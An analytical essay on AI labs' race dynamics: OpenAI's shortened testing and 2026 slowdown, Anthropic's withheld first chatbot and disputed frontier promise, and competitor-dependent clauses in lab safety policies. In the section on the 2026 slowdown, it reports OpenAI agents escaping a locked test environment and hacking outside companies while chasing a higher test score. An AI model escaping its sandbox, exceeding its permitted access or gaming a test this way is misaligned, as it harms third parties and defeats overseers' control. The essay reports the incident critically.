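The company also spent less time testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to check new models for dangers, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model, before its planned launch. Testers had been given six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and still checked thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

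Shorter testing does not prove that OpenAI's models were less safe, because automation can save time without making a test worse. Iterative deployment also offers some justification for shorter testing, since a company can correct many faults after users find them, such as a chatbot being rude or making up a citation. That justification is much weaker for a model that could help a user carry out a serious cyberattack, because the first failure might do lasting damage.

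### Slowing down in 2026

The accident that led OpenAI to slow down happened during testing and did not involve a released product. On July 21, 2026, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

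Gradual release could not have prepared Hugging Face for this attack, because the public had never used the system that carried it out. The attack also exposed a gap in OpenAI's own learning. The company acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every test and training run in which models could use tools.

Altman soon began to speak differently about the speed of AI development. He told reporters that he had discussed "the need to pace" AI with White House officials. On the podcast, he said that developers might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities.

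OpenAI then took these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Slows development of its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability |
| August 18 | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarts a large run it had paused |
| September 1 | Says Astra's safeguards are good enough for release |
| Early September | Releases Astra |
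| Late September | Says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

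Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. The article also noted that OpenAI's safety framework required suitable safeguards before the company went further. OpenAI was therefore following a rule it had already made, though doing so under pressure deserves some credit.

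Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development* excerpts a TIME interview in which Altman said, "I think it is a good time to slow down." He said OpenAI made the decision because of research findings that showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that models did not always behave as their developers intended.

TIME published longer interviews with OpenAI's leaders on August 26, in Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps". The missteps he named were about how well OpenAI had competed, not whether it should have been racing. They were in product direction and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, where "we fell behind where we wanted to be". In the same interview, he said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

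OpenAI had reasons not to slow down. Anthropic had overtaken it in annualized revenue, with more than $65 billion to OpenAI's roughly $40 billion, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop, and that the share sale was "ill-timed" and would not happen until 2027. But OpenAI also had reason to slow down, because it had just accidentally hacked another company, and carrying on as before could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits.

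The slowdown was brief. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, a little over five weeks after it disclosed the hacking, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By comparison, a lab in the hypothetical trade above would need more than four months of extra time near the end to make up for arriving a year early. OpenAI also stayed at the front of the race, a position that Astra had helped cement by mid-September, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

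### Whether Altman changed his mind

Altman's decision to slow down mostly applies his 2023 argument. He wrote then that OpenAI would grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI. The plan was to start early and deliberately slow down near the end. OpenAI carried out part of that slowdown in August, after a serious accident but well before a catastrophe, which counts against the prediction that it would wait for apocalyptic proof of the danger.

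In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it. That is stricter than anything he had promised in the essay. Later that month the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). But Altman also said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By November 30 he was calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

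He does seem to have given up his 2023 assumption that society would keep up as long as companies released AI safely and in small steps. By 2026, after OpenAI had spent more than three years releasing models in steps, he thought society might still need more time.

He has not said whether starting early was a mistake. If OpenAI's early releases brought dangerous capabilities closer, they left society with less of the time that he now wants to give it. A defender could reply that people would be even less ready if they had first encountered AI in 2026.

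## Anthropic's early restraint and its move to the frontier

Months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic decided not to release a chatbot it had built, partly because it feared starting a race. Less than two years later, it advertised a new model, Claude 3 Opus, as better than its competitors' models on most common tests. Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought the company had broken a promise.

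### Why a safety lab wanted frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which came out on March 8 of that year, gives the reasoning behind the company. In outline, it is:

1. Nobody knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, and researchers will mostly have to find out by experiment.
2. The important experiments need large models.
3. Someone therefore has to run a lab that can build large models and also puts safety first.

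Most of the argument depends on the second step, and Anthropic gave four reasons for it. The worst dangers may appear only in models close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Researchers need to see whether a method still works as models grow. And if future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

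The company admitted that this left it with "a difficult trade-off". It had to "make every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But if it was too cautious, the people who cared most about safety would be studying systems far behind the frontier, and research it considered vital would slow.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, the world needs Anthropic less. If it is hard but possible, research on frontier models could determine whether it gets done. If it is impossible, Anthropic wrote, its job would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that governments and others could prevent dangerous AI from being built. Bringing powerful models closer would then make sense only if the warning came in time and people acted on it. Anthropic said it should act as though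 safety might be impossible until it had enough evidence otherwise. Critics have since complained that it never said which findings would lead it to sound the alarm.

The document describes three restraints:

- Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks of every kind, because it does not want to speed up progress.
- It tries to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it reveals nothing about its methods.
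- It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had become smaller.

One lab can speed up another by showing that something is possible or by giving away methods, and these restraints reduce both. They do not limit how capable a model Anthropic could train, how many researchers it could hire, or how much money it could raise.

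The rule about publishing also has a gap, because Anthropic publishes methods for making models more helpful and honest, which can also improve products. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Anthropic acknowledged that RLHF makes money, but defended it as safety research because later safety methods build on it. It also cited Constitutional AI, which reduces the need for human feedback, as an early example of AI speeding up AI research.

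The wording gave Anthropic considerable leeway. "Generally" allows exceptions, and a company can be thoughtful about a demonstration and still go ahead with it. A LessWrong reader pointed out at the time that a "smaller" gap could mean Claude was still ahead of every public model when Anthropic began deploying it.

### The first Claude

Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022, when Amodei had to decide what to do with its chatbot, Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, describes Claude as far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. He chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

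Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but said it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei sounded surer in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. Anthropic felt free to release its own chatbot once another company had released one, but NDTV quoted Amodei as saying that "probably the world gained a few months". He thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

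Claude affected OpenAI despite the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman in mid-November 2022 and that he told employees to rush out a competing product. One of the four described the sudden urgency: "we got to ship this in two weeks." OpenAI had already been working on an assistant, and its officials had at one point considered launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023.

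The four people's explanation of why the chatbot came out when it did fits with Altman's explanation that OpenAI built one because outside developers had not.

If they are right, what the delay achieved depends on what one compares it with:

| What Anthropic does in 2022 | When the first popular chatbot appears |
|---|---|
| Releases Claude in late summer | Around the end of August 2022 |
| Trains Claude but holds it back, as it did | November 30, 2022 |
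| Never trains Claude | March 2023, if OpenAI keeps to the later date |

Holding Claude back delayed the first popular chatbot by about three months compared with releasing it, which matches Amodei's "few months". Anthropic brought that chatbot forward by three to four months compared with never training Claude. On these dates, Anthropic's restraint roughly cancelled out the effect of building Claude.

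OpenAI had only considered launching in March and might have launched earlier or later. A chatbot from a little-known startup might not have caused as much excitement in August as ChatGPT did in November, in which case the delay achieved less. The four people are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of them has a reason to make Anthropic share the blame for ChatGPT.

A commenter on LessWrong ranked what a lab can do with a new model by how much it speeds up the field, from best to worst: not building it, building it in complete secrecy, building it and letting competitors find out, showing it off in public, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic aimed for complete secrecy, but competitors found out about its model. That was still better than a launch, and OpenAI made the decision to release ChatGPT.

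When a lab finishes a model and holds it back, we can see how rivals respond to restraint. In this case, OpenAI sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint lasts when each firm can see that the other has slowed down. OpenAI had heard rumours that Anthropic had a chatbot, but there is no sign that it knew Anthropic had decided to wait. From the outside, a lab quietly holding back a model looks much like a lab about to launch one. Announcing the decision might have helped, but it would also have revealed that the model existed.

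### Time gained and influence lost

If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from early models, the months gained in 2022 were less useful for safety research than the same months would be now. Still, Anthropic could use them to study Claude before serving customers. Governments gained less because, as Perrigo observed, it took ChatGPT's release to get regulators' attention.

Anthropic lost influence over the public. ChatGPT became the chatbot most people knew, and Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah. It also had to follow OpenAI's choices. Around late 2024, Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

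Anthropic recovered from this loss in late 2025, when a strong update to Claude Code, its programming tool, turned the competition in its favor. OpenAI responded by putting more resources into its own coding product. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was well above OpenAI's. A lab can evidently give up a launch worth billions and still reach the front of the field a few years later. But Anthropic did so by selling to businesses, and a lab with fewer investors willing to wait might have failed.

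Meanwhile, the delay gave Anthropic credibility. Perrigo found that many people who worried about AI saw it as proof that the company would put safety ahead of money. CSET's paper on costly signals had also praised the delay. This reputation helped Anthropic attract the researchers and early investors it most wanted, and led some of them to expect that Anthropic would keep holding back.

### Claude 3 and the disputed promise

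In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models. Its public statements up to then pointed in different directions:

| Date | Occasion | Position on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Amodei on a Future of Life Institute podcast | Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", but should do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" |
| March 2023 | *Core views on AI safety* | Safety research needs frontier models, but must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology |
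| April 2023 | Leaked pitch to investors | Companies with the best models of 2025–26 will be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 announcement | Being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes |

None of these statements contains a promise to stay behind. The evidence for one comes from private conversations that people described later. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, believed after talking to Amodei that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

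Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for his early interest in scaling, recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood Anthropic's policy to be to build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only "second-best" ones and wait for someone else to go first. He thought the Claude 1 and Claude 2 releases fit this policy. One critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which was also an early investor, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

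Several Anthropic employees told a LessWrong member that the company had never explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier, though it might have been trying to do so in practice. One employee wrote that, before joining, he had heard the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He attributed the confusion to honest miscommunication, which got worse as people passed the story on. Another LessWrong member offered to bet against this explanation after talking to more of the people involved.

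A commenter who asked Anthropic reported that the company denied having any policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and said it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts support each other. Both described limits on what Anthropic would release, and the company's behaviour until 2024 was consistent with those limits. But "meaningfully" is vague, and neither man produced a written promise. Most likely, Amodei described a real intention, some listeners took it for a commitment, and Anthropic did not correct them or announce when its intention changed. The evidence is not enough to tell whether he meant to mislead anyone.

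The pitch to investors makes this look worse, because a company that plans to stay behind its rivals would not normally tell investors that the leaders will soon be too far ahead to catch. Gwern pointed out that the pitch and the plan could be compatible. Anthropic might train one of the two best models and hold back improvements, ready to release them if a new competitor appeared. That would deter newcomers without pushing OpenAI to go faster. Others found it hard to believe that anyone would invest billions on those terms.

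In November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that distinguished between breaking a promise and giving up a sincere reluctance. He argued that Anthropic's reluctance to push the frontier was probably sincere, even if it did not last, because the company had made a real sacrifice to hold back. He agreed that the company seemed to have benefited from looking reluctant, and that a broken promise would be a reason to doubt its other commitments.

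Even on Carlsmith's more generous reading, people who rely on Anthropic's statements need to know which are commitments and which are intentions. Someone who took a job there in 2022 because the company wasn't racing was relying on an intention. Anthropic meant its formal safety policy, first published in September 2023, to be firmer, but weakened that too in 2026.

### Whether Claude 3 moved the frontier

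Anthropic's main comparison measured Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, mostly against the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. A LessWrong member who collected the published scores found that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer, improved version, beat Opus on every test both had taken. Another member gave both models 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3.

After using Opus for a day, however, the member who had collected the test scores decided that it was better than GPT-4 at programming and mathematical reasoning and did advance the frontier "at least a little". Perrigo also called Claude 3 the most capable public system of its time "by some measures". Three months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64% of the problems on the company's internal programming test, compared with 38% for Opus.

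A lab can pass its rivals in small steps, none of which looks meaningful. If every lab does this, the frontier keeps moving. No one could therefore check a promise not to advance it "meaningfully" unless the promise included a number, such as a maximum lead on an agreed test.

Some observers expected Claude 3 to push OpenAI into releasing GPT-5 quickly. OpenAI released a faster model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, but did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Pressure from Anthropic may have affected what OpenAI worked on in between, but this case gives little support to the claim that one strong release forces a rival to release its next major model early.

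One defender of the launch argued that it could slow OpenAI down by reducing its funding. On this argument, investors would expect huge profits from a company that alone had the best model and would give it most of their money, but if three companies had equally good models, investors would expect lower profits from each and split the money between them. In the defender's example, OpenAI and Anthropic would each get a third of what OpenAI alone would have received.

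The argument depends on total investment staying the same or shrinking. If a second strong lab convinces investors that the technology is reliable and that they must back somebody, total investment grows, and both labs can end up with more than OpenAI would have had alone. Total investment appears to have grown, given the sums both companies have raised since then, though nobody knows what OpenAI would have raised without Anthropic. Amazon and Google also put money into Anthropic that they might otherwise have spent on their own models.

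### The founders' work at OpenAI

A 2025 critique on LessWrong argued that the dispute over Claude 3 misses the larger harm. Its author called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists" who had offered flawed safety reasons for speeding up AI. In his view, they brought powerful AI much closer, first by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then by founding a company that competed with OpenAI on capabilities, and nothing they did later could make up for that.

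Anthropic's account supports the facts behind the first charge. Anthropic wrote that several of its future founders developed scaling laws in 2019, showing that models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. The same team then "led the effort to train GPT-3", which Anthropic called arguably the first modern large language model. Four of Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, co-wrote the scaling laws paper.

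The scaling laws paper was unusually helpful to competitors. It let a company estimate how much a model would improve before spending ten times as much on it, which made the spending much easier to justify. Amodei and his colleagues also published papers on GPT-3 and on RLHF, the technique that later helped make chatbots pleasant to use. Anthropic's founders had already published some of the most useful capabilities research by the time the company adopted its rule against publishing such work.

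The critic guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. He pointed out that even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean could not persuade Google's executives to invest much more in language models. He also thought OpenAI might have run short of money and computing power if the team had scaled its models more slowly.

"A few years" is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Google had built LaMDA and PaLM by early 2022, though it may have done so partly because GPT-3 existed. The critic acknowledged that Ilya Sutskever also supported scaling at OpenAI and officially directed the work on GPT, so OpenAI might have continued without Amodei. The founders' work very likely made large language models arrive earlier, but the difference could be months or years.

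According to the critic, Amodei's team went first because they thought someone else would soon scale up language models anyway. They also worried about a compute overhang, as Altman did, and wanted time to make the most capable models safe before less careful companies caught up. Getting that time required OpenAI to hold back what it built, but OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 soon after training it. Amodei's team had controlled the research but not the product, which is one reason a separate company could look attractive to them.

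An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the critique's factual claims were wrong and that it relied on unreliable sources. He also disagreed that Anthropic had published no important safety research. He called the critique "one-sided and uncharitable" and said he would have quit and spoken out years earlier if he had agreed with it. Before joining, he had written down what would make him leave, including severe or wilful violations of the company's safety policy. His reply is evidence that a well-informed insider still had faith in the company. But he said he had no time for a detailed response, and he did not address the claim about scaling laws and GPT-3.

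Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round, defended his own part more specifically. He thought the founders would have raised an equivalent sum from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, if he and Moskovitz had refused. He acknowledged that signalling approval of the company was a real downside, and that his safety donations might not make up for the harm. His argument implies that his money made little difference to the speed of AI, but not that Anthropic itself made little difference.

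Another commenter argued that the critique overvalues time, because if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on frontier models, the main result is that people who don't worry build them, and progress slows only slightly. How much this matters depends on whether cautious researchers behave differently inside a competitive company. The team did so with the first Claude, but during its years at OpenAI it lost control of what it made.

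### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith accepted much of the case against Anthropic before he joined the company to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He thought that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in a catastrophe. He also agreed that the company's researchers had sped up AI, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models.

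He still thought Anthropic did more good than harm. A frontier lab can do some things better than anyone else, such as studying the most advanced models and sharing the results, showing the public how a model can behave dangerously, and giving weight to calls for regulation or a pause. He judged that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweighed its "marginal role" in worsening the race. He thought the current AI industry would be worse without Anthropic.

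Carlsmith thought a fair version of that thought experiment had to include what Anthropic's employees would have achieved elsewhere if the company did not exist. Many might be working on safety at universities, charities, governments or other labs. He considered the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic a real concern, and one possible reason the company might do more harm than good.

The LessWrong critic judged everything the founders had done since their time at OpenAI, whereas Carlsmith was deciding whether to work at a company that already existed, in a race that would continue without it.

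Carlsmith did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own, partly because some of its competitors planned to go ahead whatever anyone else did. But he thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race and devote itself to safety research or advocacy. He wished he were more confident that it would do so "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary".

A commenter on the essay said it read like a full justification for *not* taking the job, and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of campaigning for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and its rivals. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith also had a personal interest in the answer, since he was about to receive a salary and shares from Anthropic. He tried to limit the influence of that interest by planning his finances so he could afford to leave.

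Much of the good Carlsmith hoped for depended on choices Anthropic had yet to make, and he was wary of relying on it to make choices that would badly damage its business. Its decision to withhold Claude in 2022 is among the best evidence that it would make such choices. But Anthropic was then a small startup with no product. It now has customers and public shareholders, so a similar delay would cost it far more.

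## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 without having publicly promised to do so. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it withdrew that promise and replaced part of it with conditional commitments, which weaken or lapse depending on what rivals do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already included similar conditions in their policies.

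### The promise of 2023

Anthropic built the policy from if-then rules:

1. It named capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. It matched each threshold to a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL).
3. It tested its models regularly to see whether they were getting close to a threshold.
4. If it could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, confirms that this covered development as well as deployment.

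The rules had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, a set of protections meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting chemical or biological weapons. To meet that standard it developed better classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material. But Anthropic left the higher levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined, so its promise to pause was clearest for the dangers that were easiest to handle.

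Anthropic could always revise the policy, and in earlier versions it warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It had already loosened several rules for reasons unrelated to competition. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that outsiders who got around the safeguards were the bigger danger.

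### What Anthropic removed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the rewrite. The old policy committed Anthropic to making its models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now argues that if it stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

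Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar explanation in the TIME article "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". He said it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

Anthropic (2026) named two further problems when it announced the change. One was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but it could not persuade other companies and governments to do the same with such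 uncertain evidence.

The other problem was that the highest standards might be impossible for any company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

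These are reasonable objections to the old policy, but they don't all support the same remedy. If thresholds are hard to read, a company can set them lower or wait when in doubt. If a safeguard is impossible, a promise to pause without it means a long pause, as the 2023 wording implied. Only the argument about competitors explains why Anthropic should go ahead. Yet Anthropic changed the promise in advance, acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

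The timing of the rewrite suggests a reason for it. On February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. A supporter could see this as a company admitting early that it may be unable to keep its word, while a critic could say Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep.

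Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a two-part policy, under which it discloses more to outsiders but promises them less. One part lists what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do. The other sets out what it thinks every developer should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous its models are and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

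### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. In version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, the appendix covers three scenarios:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
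- **All competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will delay as needed to match or exceed their protections.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

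TIME summarised the remaining commitment as a promise to delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The actual wording is stricter in one respect, because in the first scenario Anthropic has to show that the risk is contained, which makes uncertainty about the risk a reason to delay.

It is looser in another respect, because it applies only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified the second test in July 2026. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged, the threshold would not be crossed, because Anthropic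 would expect the existing trend to continue. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon might also fall short of the threshold. Anthropic promises protections against that danger at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise a delay.

The two scenarios leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a month from building a highly capable model, and one rival cannot show that its model is safe. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because of the rival that can't show safety. People worry most about a close race with a careless competitor like this one, but Anthropic has promised only that it "would strongly consider" a pause in that case.

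However, Anthropic has required additional approval when a major argument for going ahead is that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Risk Reports, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

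### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

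Under an exception for "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its safety requirements in an area if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

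The summary OpenAI published alongside the clause mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the full text, an unreleased model can also trigger the clause. It is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm the safeguards on a model that a competitor has not released.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement, so OpenAI might never have to announce an adjustment.

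Google DeepMind used vaguer language in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so the current wording may differ.

| Policy | What can release the lab from a safeguard or delay | Who decides |
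|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has no significant lead, and cannot confirm that all close competitors are safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the comparison with rivals is a major reason |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
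| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google's internal review councils |

In each case the company that wants the exception also judges whether it applies. Anthropic's extra approval is the strongest check of the three, although the board and the Trust are part of Anthropic's own governance.

OpenAI's clause may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it rated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. The company's August slowdown on Astra shows that a policy with an exception for rivals can still slow a lab down.

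### How one exception leads to another

In an invented example, four labs are scored out of 100 for the strength of their safeguards. Labs A, C and D start at 90. Lab B, a small newcomer, releases a powerful model with safeguards of 40. Lab A loses customers to B and uses its exception to relax its safeguards. C considers B too small to matter, but it can't ignore A, so it relaxes its safeguards too. D then relaxes its own because C has.

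Where they end up depends on the rule they follow:

| Rule for using the exception | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab may match the rival it cites | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| It must stay 5 points above that rival | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| It must stay 5 points above, and never go below 70 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| It must stay 5 points above, and may not cite a rival that is itself using an exception | 45 | 90 | 90 |

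The second rule resembles OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. It prevents each lab from undercutting the last, but the careless newcomer still roughly determines how strong everyone's safeguards end up. A fixed minimum protects the public even when B is as reckless as it seems. Anthropic's plans that don't depend on rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, work like a minimum for the dangers they cover. Under the last rule, safeguards weaken by one step and no further, but none of the three labs has adopted it.

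Outside confirmation helps when the first lab is wrong about its rival. Labs do act on poor information about each other, as OpenAI reportedly did when it hurried the launch of ChatGPT because of rumours about Claude. If an independent inspector found that B's safeguards were at 80, A could go no lower than 85 under the second rule, and C and D would have no reason to change their safeguards. But if the inspector confirms that B is careless, A can relax its safeguards as before.

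Public notice exposes A to criticism from customers, employees and governments, which may make A reluctant to use the exception at all. But it also gives C reliable evidence that A has lowered its safeguards, which C needs to use its own exception. Notice works better if A also has to say when it will restore its safeguards. OpenAI's clause does not require it to raise its safeguards again if the rival improves.

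OpenAI's condition about overall risk might seem to prevent the slide, but it can fail when labs apply it one at a time. Suppose B's model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The other three each have a 1% chance with full safeguards and a 4% chance with weaker ones, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident then rises as follows:

| | Chance of an accident | Increase |
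|---|---|---|
| Only B is careless | 12.7% | – |
| A relaxes | 15.3% | 2.6 points |
| C relaxes | 17.9% | 2.6 points |
| D relaxes | 20.4% | 2.5 points |

If the labs treat any increase under three percentage points as too small to matter, each can honestly say that it met the condition, even though together they have raised the risk by nearly eight points. Measuring every increase from the original 12.7% would allow A to relax but stop C from doing so.

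This arithmetic works for accidents, because a second model that escapes its developer's control is a second danger. Misuse is different because if anyone can already use B's model to plan an attack, attackers will choose it, and A's safeguards will stop few of them. An exception for marginal risk is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for dangers that come from the model itself. OpenAI applies the same clause to both, covering self-improving AI as well as biological weapons and hacking.

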